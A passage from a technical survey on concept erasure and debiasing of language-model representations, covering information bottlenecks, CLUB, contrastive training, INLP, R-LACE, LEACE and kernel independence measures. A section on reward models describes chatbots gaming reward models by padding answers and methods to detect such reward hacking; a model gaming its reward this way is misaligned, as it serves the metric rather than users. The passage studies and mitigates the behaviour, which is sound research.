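Diverse adversaries produced the smallest gap, and it varied less between runs. Accuracy rose because dialect was a misleading clue in the balanced test data. Although the model's decisions became much less biased, the last hidden layer, from which the adversaries were supposed to remove dialect information, still revealed the dialect almost as well as before.

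Han and colleagues attribute this to the fixed encoder and advise fine-tuning the pretrained model against the adversaries too. That may not be the whole reason, since the two trainable layers could have discarded the dialect information. The adversaries' learning rate was also a tenth of the main model's, which may have left them too weak to detect the dialect. Repeated linear projection, which they included for comparison, had the opposite result. It lowered the probe's accuracy on the hidden layer to 66.6%, but the gap was still 25.1 points and task accuracy dropped to 68.5%.

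### The information bottleneck

An information bottleneck needs neither an adversary nor a named bias. It penalises all information about the text and keeps only what helps predict the label:

L = β I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

X is the text, or the pretrained model's vector for it, Z the compressed representation and Y the task label. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model, so the variational version replaces them with bounds:

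L = β KL[p(z | x) ‖ r(z)] − log q(y | z)

The last term is the task head's ordinary loss. For the other term, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in z, and training draws z at random from that distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution lies from a reference r(z) that is the same for every text. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cost of one number is

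½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8 to the penalty. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, but it is pure noise, so it gives the head no information about the text. As β rises, the encoder keeps only information that lowers the prediction loss by more than the penalty for keeping it.

The bottleneck might keep a shortcut and drop a subtler feature, because the shortcut helps predict the label in the training data and may take little information to record. Word overlap, for example, takes only one bit. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, expected a compact representation to favour deeper features instead, reasoning that a model needs many shortcuts to match the performance of a few deeper features.

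They trained BERT on 6,000 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested it on 15 inference datasets. The bottleneck improved accuracy on 13 of them. Across all 15, the average gain was 5.5 points after training on SNLI and 3.8 points after training on MultiNLI. These averages are somewhat inflated because they chose the settings separately for each target dataset, using labelled examples from it. But weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, improved accuracy by only about 1 point on average.

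The results on the hard subsets do not clearly show that the bottleneck removes shortcuts. In models trained on SNLI, it raised accuracy on the hard subset from 65.7% to 68.4%, twice the gain on the full test set. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on the hard subset and 1.9 on the full set, which looks more like a general benefit of regularisation when data are scarce. In the experiments on ordinary accuracy, the bottleneck's advantage on MultiNLI shrank from 3.7 points with 200 training examples to 1.1 with 6,000.

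The probing results are much stronger. A new classifier that received only the hypothesis representation reached 53.7% accuracy on SNLI with ordinary BERT and 36.7% with the bottleneck, where chance is about 33%. On MultiNLI, the figures were 44.0% and 35.8%. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained this classifier on noisy samples of z, while the task head uses the mean of z at test time. A classifier trained on the means might recover more bias information.

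### Upper bounds on mutual information

If the bias has a name, the penalty can target it alone. Pushing down a lower bound on the information guarantees nothing, so the natural alternative is an upper bound. The contrastive log-ratio upper bound, or CLUB, starts with a network q that predicts the bias label from z. For a batch of N texts, it is

I_CLUB = (1/N) Σᵢ [log q(bᵢ | zᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ | zᵢ)]

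The first term measures how well q predicts each text's own bias label, and the second measures how well the same predictions fit labels drawn at random from the batch. If z contains no information about the bias, the two should be equal.

Suppose a yes-or-no bias is balanced, and the best possible classifier gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 for every text and is right 90% of the time. The true mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. If q is that classifier, CLUB gives −0.47 + 1.74, or 1.27 bits, which is above the true value as intended. But if q gives both answers a probability of 0.5 for every text, the two terms cancel and CLUB is zero, although the information is still 0.53 bits. CLUB is therefore an upper bound only when q is accurate. If the encoder keeps bias information in a form q can't detect, the estimate can be too low, as it can with an adversary.

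Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021) used CLUB in *FairFil* to reduce gender bias in BERT's sentence vectors without retraining BERT. They trained a one-layer filter on top of BERT with 183,060 sentences. For each sentence, they made a copy with the gendered words swapped, turning "He is good at playing his basketball" into "She is good at playing her basketball". One part of the loss, InfoNCE, rewards the filter when a sentence's new vector can be used to pick out its own copy from the copies of all 128 sentences in the batch. The CLUB part penalises information in the new vector about the original gendered word.

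The average size of the SEAT effect in pretrained BERT fell from 0.354 to 0.179 with the matching loss alone and to 0.150 with CLUB added. After fine-tuning with the filter in place, accuracy on three tasks was 0.5 to 1.1 points lower than with ordinary BERT. The SEAT result is weak evidence that the bias was removed, because Cheng and colleagues did not train a probe, and SEAT cannot show that bias is absent. Some individual scores also got worse. In the model fine-tuned for sentiment, the effect for names and career words rose from 0.036 to 0.218.

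In theory, the matching loss also does not force the filter to remove gender, even though it maximises the information shared by the two vectors. With only two genders, the swapped copy of a sentence about a man is always about a woman, so the filter can use gender to rule out every copy about a man. Only the CLUB term directly pushes gender out, and it accounted for the smaller part of the improvement.

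### Contrastive training against shortcuts

Contrastive training pulls the representations of some examples together and pushes others apart. Mendelson and Belinkov had speculated that removing bias information could improve predictions on unfamiliar data. Lyu and colleagues pursued both aims by choosing the examples so that a shortcut would be useless for telling them apart. For a training example i, their loss is

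L = −(1/|P|) Σ over j in P of log [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) / Σ over k in N of exp(zᵢ·zₖ / τ)]

P contains examples with the same label as i, and N contains the examples to push away from i. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. At the paper's value of 0.04, raising zᵢ·zⱼ by 0.1 multiplies exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) by about 12.

The debiasing comes from how P and N are chosen. Suppose example i has the premise "The cook and the pilot slept" and the hypothesis "The cook slept", which is entailment with full word overlap. A useful member of P is another entailment without the overlap, such as "The cook slept" and "Somebody was asleep". A useful member of N has full overlap but a different label, such as "The cook called the pilot" and "The pilot called the cook". An encoder that relies on overlap would group example i with the member of N instead of the member of P.

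Lyu and colleagues find such examples with a TinyBERT bias model. They fill P with the 150 training examples least similar to i among those that the bias model gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6. They add to N the example with a different label that is closest to i in the bias model's representation. They repeat that search at every pass through the data because the bias model changes as it trains. The contrastive loss has a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary task loss has a weight of 0.9.

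The table compares ordinary fine-tuned BERT with the contrastive model.

| Training data | Bias probed | Compression | Probe accuracy | Challenge set | Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Overlap | 3.29 → 2.79 | 88.8% → 85.4% | HANS | 61.2% → 68.3% |
| SNLI | Overlap | 4.39 → 3.14 | 93.8% → 90.6% | Scrambled word order | 72.7% → 86.4% |
| FEVER | Negation | 2.57 → 2.21 | 81.8% → 78.3% | FEVER-Symmetric | 56.5% → 63.3% |

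The method achieved both aims without changing ordinary accuracy on any of the three datasets. By comparison, a product of experts reached 67.3% on HANS but lost 2.5 points on MultiNLI. However, the biases were still easy to recover. Compression for overlap in the debiased MultiNLI model was higher than the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured in BERT before fine-tuning, so the method seems to prevent only part of the increase that fine-tuning causes.

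These results also do not show that lower extractability caused the higher scores. Lyu and colleagues expanded the training set with the examples that the bias model got wrong, which gives counterexamples to the shortcut more weight and could improve HANS accuracy by itself. They tested versions without the special choice of examples but did not report how extractable the biases were in them. In the version with ordinary contrastive training, HANS accuracy fell to 63.2%. The gain also depends on the settings, and the published settings were the ones that did best on HANS. With a confidence threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.6, HANS accuracy was 64.9%.

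### Reward models and the length of answers

Researchers now apply information penalties to the reward models used to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which are usually longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. The chatbot then scores well by padding its answers, a case of reward hacking. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning increased Qwen3-8B's average response on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

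Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, put an information bottleneck inside the reward model. It compresses each response into a vector that should predict people's preferences while carrying as little other information about the text as possible. They also use these vectors to detect reward hacking. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for responses written before reinforcement learning, the squared distance of a new response z from them is

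D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If a vector has only a single number, D² is the square of its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. The method flags responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. A rising share of flagged responses is a sign that the chatbot is exploiting the reward model. Reinforcement learning can also penalize the distance. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers. They used GPT-4 to identify these responses, so the result depends partly on GPT-4's classifications.

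As with the inference models, nothing in this bottleneck identifies length as the thing to remove. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make this objection and penalise named biases with CLUB instead. Their method, DIR, labels each pair of responses with a bias attribute b, such as which one is longer. Let H be the reward model's last hidden states for both responses. The predicted preference depends only on H, so it cannot contain more information about b than H does:

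I(preference; b) ≤ I(H; b) ≤ I_CLUB(H; b)

Training alternates between two steps. First, a small network q learns to predict b from H. Then the reward model learns from people's preferences, while the CLUB penalty discourages it from encoding b. The penalty has the wrong sign in the printed algorithm and would reward the bias if implemented literally, but the intended sign is clear from the text. Li and colleagues applied the method to length, formatting and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and found that it reduced all three biases and improved the resulting chatbots on a range of benchmarks.

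The weakness that Elazar and Goldberg found also applies to DIR, because q learns from hidden states that change during training. The second inequality holds only if q stays accurate as they change, which can be checked by freezing the finished reward model and training a new classifier to predict which response is longer. Removing all length information could also make the reward model worse, since longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete.

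Other recent methods correct the reward more directly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) trains an ordinary reward model, fits a small model to the nonlinear relation between length and reward, and uses that relation to correct the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the reward model's training and reports better results than a simple length penalty.

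The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* only rescales the rewards. With it, Qwen3-8B's average response grew by 7 tokens, to 1,178, while its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. At least for length, which can be measured directly, developers can prevent the unwanted behaviour without removing the information from any representation.

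## Erasing what a linear classifier can recover

An adversary trained alongside an encoder gives only a lower bound on the bias information that remains, so it can fail without anyone noticing. Researchers can get an exact guarantee if they aim only to prevent linear classifiers from recovering the bias. They leave the trained model unchanged and edit the vectors it produces. This is a form of concept erasure, which means changing representations so that a classifier can no longer recover a named property from them.

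### What linear guardedness requires

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give the definition that most later work uses. Let z be a representation and b an attribute, such as gender, with the values 0 and 1. A linear predictor computes the score w·z + c, and a loss L measures how badly the score fits b. The representation linearly guards the attribute if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant score, which ignores z:

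min over w, c: E[L(w·z + c, b)] = min over c: E[L(c, b)]

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss that logistic regression minimises are convex, but the error rate is not.

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when both groups have the same mean vector. Half of the proof, that equal means imply guardedness, follows from the convexity of the loss. If every vector in a group is replaced with the group's mean, each score becomes the group's average score, and the expected loss cannot rise. When the two means are equal, every text then gets the same score, so some constant does at least as well as the original linear predictor.

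For the other half, start logistic regression from its best constant score, which gives every text the probability p, the share of texts with b = 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then

E[(p − b)z] = −Cov(z, b) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means. If the means differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small change to w lowers the loss. The same equation shows that equal means and zero covariance between representation and attribute are one condition. It also means that every linear score has the same average in both groups. The result extends to attributes with more than two values.

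### Equal means, different groups

Suppose group A lies at −1 and +1 on a line and group B at −2 and +2, with all four points equally likely. Both groups have mean 0, so the best weight for logistic regression is zero, and its loss is one bit per label, the same as for guessing. Yet a threshold at 1.5, with points above it labelled B and the rest labelled A, is right 75% of the time.

The threshold is a linear classifier, but the guarantee does not rule it out because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression could imitate the threshold with the score z − 1.5. Its losses at −1, 1 and 2 would be 0.11, 0.68 and 0.68 bits, but its confident mistake at −2 would add a loss of 5.09 bits. The average loss would be 1.64 bits, worse than guessing.

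The difference is larger in a more lopsided example. If group A always lies at 0, while 99% of group B lies at 1 and the rest at −99, the means are still equal. With groups of equal size, a threshold at 0.5 is right 99.5% of the time. Ranking texts by z places a random member of B above a random member of A 99% of the time, an AUC of 0.99. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal means do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5 for every linear score. But a logistic probe fitted to optimality on the same data gives every text the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5, and an auditor who uses only that probe will miss the difference between the groups.

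The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. In the four-point example, the absolute value of z is 1 throughout group A and 2 throughout group B, so a network with one hidden layer can separate the groups perfectly by computing it. Equal means therefore prevent a linear head trained with a convex loss from recovering the attribute, but a deeper network that receives the same vectors may still recover it.

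### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) set a similar goal before the equal-means result existed. They wanted no linear classifier to predict the attribute more accurately than always choosing the majority group. The four-point example fails this standard. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is the repeated projection that amnesic probing uses. In each round, they train a linear classifier with weights w to predict b, then replace every vector z with z − w(w·z)/(w·w). They stop when a new classifier does no better than the majority choice.

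After each projection, w·z is 0 for every text, so the old classifier can no longer tell the texts apart. A new classifier can often still partly predict the attribute from another direction. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so every round removes another dimension.

On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "he" and "she" reduced it only to 80.7%. After all 35 rounds, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The neighbours of occupation words also kept most of their bias, and the correlation Gonen and Goldberg used to measure it fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

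The method does more damage to richer representations. BERT represents each biography in Bias in Bios as a vector with only 768 dimensions, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in succession on these vectors. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### The minimax game of R-LACE

INLP trains the best classifier it can and then disables it, but it never looks for the direction whose removal would do the most harm to all classifiers. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for that direction by setting up a game between a linear predictor θ and a projection P:

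min over θ, max over P: Σₙ L(θ·(Pzₙ), bₙ)

Training adjusts the predictor to lower its loss on the attribute, and adjusts the projection to raise that loss by removing k directions. The two are trained together, as in adversarial training, but the encoder stays fixed. Because the projection can only delete directions, it cannot raise the loss by flipping the sign of a feature.

Projections are awkward to optimise because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) therefore allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, including matrices that shrink a direction without deleting it. The algorithm repeatedly changes θ slightly to lower the loss, changes P slightly to raise it, and then moves P to the nearest allowed matrix.

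The table shows results for frozen BERT vectors of the biographies, which the team first reduced to 300 dimensions. Always choosing the majority gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy, linear classifier | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
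| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Removing a single well-chosen direction prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender and lowered occupation accuracy by 0.3 points, while INLP needed to remove about 100 directions and lowered it by 7.2 points. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict occupations, removing one R-LACE direction reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6%, with almost no effect on occupation prediction. Gender could still be recovered more than 99% of the time from BERT models trained with gradient reversal on the same task.

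Ravfogel and colleagues also solved the game exactly for linear regression. The best direction to remove is the covariance between representation and attribute. INLP instead removes the direction of the regression weights, which is usually different. For a yes-or-no attribute, the covariance points along the difference between the group means, so a developer can find it without solving the game. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that mean projection, a single projection along this difference, hides gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changes the words' neighbours less.

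R-LACE did not improve protection against nonlinear classifiers. Two kinds of nonlinear classifier still recovered gender from GloVe vectors with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE was applied.

### The closed form of LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also makes the means equal, but it changes the vectors as little as possible. Its formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[z])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE finds the part of each whitened vector that is linearly related to the attribute, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector.

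For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula can be written next to the earlier methods. Let δ be the difference between the group means, Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors, and v = Σ⁻¹δ, which is proportional to the weights of a least-squares classifier. If the overall mean is 0, the edited vectors are:

| Method | Edited vector |
|---|---|
| INLP, one round with a least-squares classifier | z − v(v·z)/(v·v) |
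| Mean projection | z − δ(δ·z)/(δ·δ) |
| LEACE | z − δ(v·z)/(v·δ) |

INLP uses the classifier's weights v both to measure the attribute and to choose the direction of the edit. This leaves part of the mean difference δ in place unless v and δ are parallel. Mean projection uses δ for both, which removes the difference but also deletes anything else that varies along δ. LEACE uses v to estimate how strongly each text expresses the attribute, then subtracts that amount along δ.

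An example from Belrose and colleagues has four equally likely points with coordinates (x₁, x₂). The first coordinate is unrelated to the group, and the second is x₁ + 1 in group B and x₁ − 1 in group A. The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). The variances are 1 and 2 and the covariance is 1, which gives v = (−2, 2) and v·δ = 4. LEACE then subtracts

(0, 2) × (−2x₁ + 2x₂)/4 = (0, x₂ − x₁)

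and turns every point into (x₁, x₁).

| Original point | Group | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | B | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | B | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | A | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
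| Equal means? | | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After one round of INLP, the group means still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A second round sets both coordinates to zero, erasing the harmless x₁ as well. Mean projection sets only x₂ to zero. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the best estimate of x₂ that is uncorrelated with the group, and its average squared change is half that of mean projection.

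LEACE has this freedom because equal means require only that the edit sends δ to zero and do not restrict where the edited vectors end up. LEACE can therefore replace each coordinate with the closest linear combination of features that is uncorrelated with the attribute. After whitening, uncorrelated combinations are at right angles, so an orthogonal projection finds this replacement. Because each coordinate's replacement is the closest possible, the total change is smallest even if some coordinates count more than others.

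LEACE reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression probe for gender to chance by removing one direction from BERT's biography vectors. It ran about 100 times faster than the earlier methods. The occupation classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the shares of men and women whose occupation it classified correctly, measured as a root mean square across occupations, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, even though linear predictors could no longer recover gender from those vectors.

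LEACE's smaller edit does not help every application. In the example, mean projection gives (x₁, 0) and LEACE gives (x₁, x₁), and a new linear head can recover x₁ equally well from either. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that projections that delete the same directions give identical predictions once a linear head is retrained without regularisation. The choice of projection matters if the head is regularised or, as is usual in a large language model, frozen.

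They tested the frozen case by editing the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measuring how an occupation word affected the odds of "he" over "she". Before the edit, a one-unit rise in the word's stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6, and a one-unit rise in its factual gender score, which distinguishes "waiter" from "waitress", multiplied them by 15.7. LEACE lowered the two factors to 0.85 and 12.1, and SAL, a generalisation of mean projection, lowered them to 0.80 and 5.9. Both methods removed the stereotype, but LEACE kept far more of the factual gender information. LEACE kept less of it in Llama 3 8B, where the factual factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7. The team's own extension, SPLINCE, aims to prevent this type of loss.

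### New texts and single occupations

LEACE makes the means exactly equal only on the texts used to fit it. On new texts, a small difference usually remains because the fitted means and covariances contain sampling error. He et al. show that, for a strong signal, the squared difference in whitened coordinates is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of texts used for fitting. A probe tested on the fitting texts cannot detect this difference because the means are equal there.

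Women and men can also have equal means across a whole dataset but different means within an occupation. Suppose female nurses lie at 1 and male nurses at −1, while female surgeons lie at −1 and male surgeons at 1. If all four groups are the same size, the overall means of women and men are both 0, yet anyone who knows a person's occupation can tell their gender from their position. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had noticed this risk in INLP, so in their biography experiments they trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. He and colleagues found that this kind of leakage persisted after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

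### Erasing a concept at every layer

Later layers can rebuild information removed from an earlier one, as amnesic probing experiments on BERT showed. They do this by turning nonlinear traces of the information into a linear signal. Erasing it at every layer would prevent this, but INLP does too much damage to use repeatedly. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left a classifier above chance, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so some effects in earlier amnesic probing experiments may have come from INLP's damage to other information.

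Belrose and colleagues call their layer-by-layer procedure concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the input of the first layer, apply it, and run the layer on the edited vectors. They then repeat this for each later layer, using the vectors that reach it after the earlier edits. Fitting LEACE for every layer on the unedited model would not work, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

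They applied this to part-of-speech information in LLaMA and Pythia models, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the edits and the same number to test them. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Unedited | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
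|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random removal did almost no harm, so the models rely on part-of-speech information or on features closely tied to it. How much they rely on it is less certain, because SAL removes the same linear information as LEACE but did more damage. Some of SAL's damage must therefore be collateral, and some of LEACE's may be too. Pythia 12B did worse after LEACE than a predictor that ignores context. Part of speech is basic to predicting words, so these losses are little guide to how much removing gender would harm a model. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

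Repeated use of LEACE also exposed a numerical problem. LEACE can lengthen vectors, as when it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), and in some models the vectors grew until the output became invalid. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, so the team blended the two:

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

P is the LEACE matrix and Q is the orthogonal projection. The value of α was chosen so that the total variance of the vectors did not increase. Both matrices send δ to zero, so every blend of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

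### How a multiclass head can recover the attribute

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that a linear head can sometimes use an attribute that linear predictors cannot recover, though developers often assume otherwise. They call a representation ε-guarded if it contains less than ε of usable information about the attribute for log-linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. They then ask whether someone who sees only the head's predicted label could infer the attribute.

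If linear classifiers can barely predict the group from z, the yes-or-no answers of a linear head reveal little about it. A second classifier that predicts the group from the answer alone can only repeat the answer, reverse it or ignore it, so it is also a linear classifier of z. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε in accuracy, the rate of "yes" answers can differ between the groups by at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear classifier beats guessing by 1 percentage point, the rates can differ by at most 2 points.

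The bound depends on accuracy, and equal means do not limit accuracy. In the four-point example, the threshold at 1.5 is 25 percentage points more accurate than guessing. Half of group B and none of group A lie above it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Low usable information does not guarantee low accuracy either. A classifier that always gives the correct group a probability of 51% is always right, but its loss is 0.97 bits, only 0.03 below guessing.

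With three or more classes, the head can recover the attribute completely. For example, on the same four points, a head can give its three classes the scores −2z − 3, 0 and 2z − 3 and predict the class with the highest score.

| z | Group | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | B | 1 | 0 | −7 | 1 |
| −1 | A | −1 | 0 | −5 | 2 |
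| 1 | A | −5 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | −7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A prediction of class 2 always means group A, and a prediction of either other class always means group B. Each score has the same average in both groups, as linear guardedness requires. The predicted class still reveals the group because the head picks the highest score, and that step is not linear. If the classes were occupations, the predicted occupation would reveal the person's group.

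Ravfogel and colleagues use a two-dimensional version, in which one group occupies two opposite quadrants and the other occupies the remaining two. A four-class head can give each quadrant its own label. They prove that the same can happen whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group.

They tested this on BERT's vectors for biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. With two classes, classifier heads trained to reveal gender revealed only part of it, and heads trained on pairs of occupations revealed much less. With four to eight classes, the heads trained to reveal gender recovered almost all of it. This shows that a softmax classifier could recover the information, but an ordinary occupation classifier, which isn't trained to reveal gender, might use little of it.

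Nonlinear probes recovered gender after both INLP and R-LACE, so deeper networks can recover an erased attribute without a specially built head. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes INLP, R-LACE and LEACE as protecting only against linear adversaries. Some nonlinear methods apply LEACE as a first step. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does so because its own objective makes the groups' distributions similar but does not explicitly force their means to be equal. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide an attribute from nonlinear predictors in general without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

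## Erasing what any classifier can recover

To hide a bias from every classifier, not just linear ones, a representation z must be nonlinearly guarded, so that no predictor of any form has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This amounts to statistical independence, meaning that z has the same distribution in both groups. If the distributions differ anywhere, some classifier can use the difference to predict the group.

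The four points that showed the limits of equal means also illustrate independence. Group A lies at −1 and +1, and group B at −2 and +2. If an edit replaces each number with its sign, each group lies half at −1 and half at +1. No classifier can then tell the groups apart, but the sign is still available for other tasks. Replacing every number with 0 would also achieve independence, but would leave no information. A useful method therefore has to reduce dependence on the bias and preserve everything else.

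### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

Zero covariance, the condition behind linear guardedness, rules out only linear relations. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks whether any smooth function of z covaries with any function of the bias label. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

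which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n texts, the usual estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity of every pair of representations. L contains the similarity of every pair of bias labels, which is 1 for two texts from the same group and 0 otherwise. H subtracts the averages, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For two groups of equal size, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity of pairs from the same group and the average similarity of pairs from different groups. The table shows this calculation for the four points, with σ = 1 and each point also paired with itself.

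| Points | Kernel | Same group | Different groups | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Product z × z′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Gaussian | 0.534 | 0.309 | 0.056 |
| Signs only | Gaussian | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0 |

The product kernel detects only linear dependence, so it misses the difference between the groups. With the Gaussian kernel, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. A small value is harder to interpret, because multiplying every vector by a tiny number makes all the similarities close to 1 and HSIC close to 0 without removing any information. Methods that minimise HSIC therefore rescale the vectors before measuring it.

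### Linear erasure in a kernel space

An older idea is to apply linear erasure to nonlinear features of the vectors. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) does this with the minimax game behind R-LACE. Both players in that game use the vectors only through inner products, so replacing the inner product with a kernel is equivalent to first mapping every vector into a larger feature space. kSAL extends SAL in the same way.

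The four points show the weakness of this approach. Suppose the kernel's features are z and z². Group A becomes (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and group B becomes (−2, 4) and (2, 4). The group means differ only in the second feature, so linear erasure makes that feature constant. No linear predictor in this space can now recover the group, but the first feature is still z, so an adversary can recover the group by squaring it.

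Even with a Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features, an adversary can apply a nonlinear function to what remains after erasure. Akbari and colleagues point out that the approach guarantees independence only if the mapped vectors roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, for which zero covariance implies independence.

### Spreading groups out or matching them

Two methods from 2022 and 2023 use the rate-distortion function R(Z), which *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022) defines as the minimum number of bits per vector needed to encode a set of vectors Z at a given precision. Vectors that spread out in more directions need more bits. FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), trains a network to spread out the vectors within each group. KRaM, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023),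 extends this to continuous attributes, such as age. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives its objective as

max R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − r₀|

Here K records how similar the texts' bias labels are, R(Z | K) is the rate within groups of similar labels, and r₀ is the rate of the original vectors. The penalty keeps the whole set about as spread out as before, so each group can spread further only by overlapping with the others.

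Overlap in this sense does not guarantee independence, because the standard formula for R depends only on the vectors' variances and covariances around zero. Suppose z is −1 for half of group A and +1 for the other half, while in group B it is 0 for half the members, −√2 for a quarter and +√2 for a quarter. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so their rates are equal, but a classifier that uses the absolute value of z can separate them perfectly.

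LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, matches the groups' distributions directly. It learns an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

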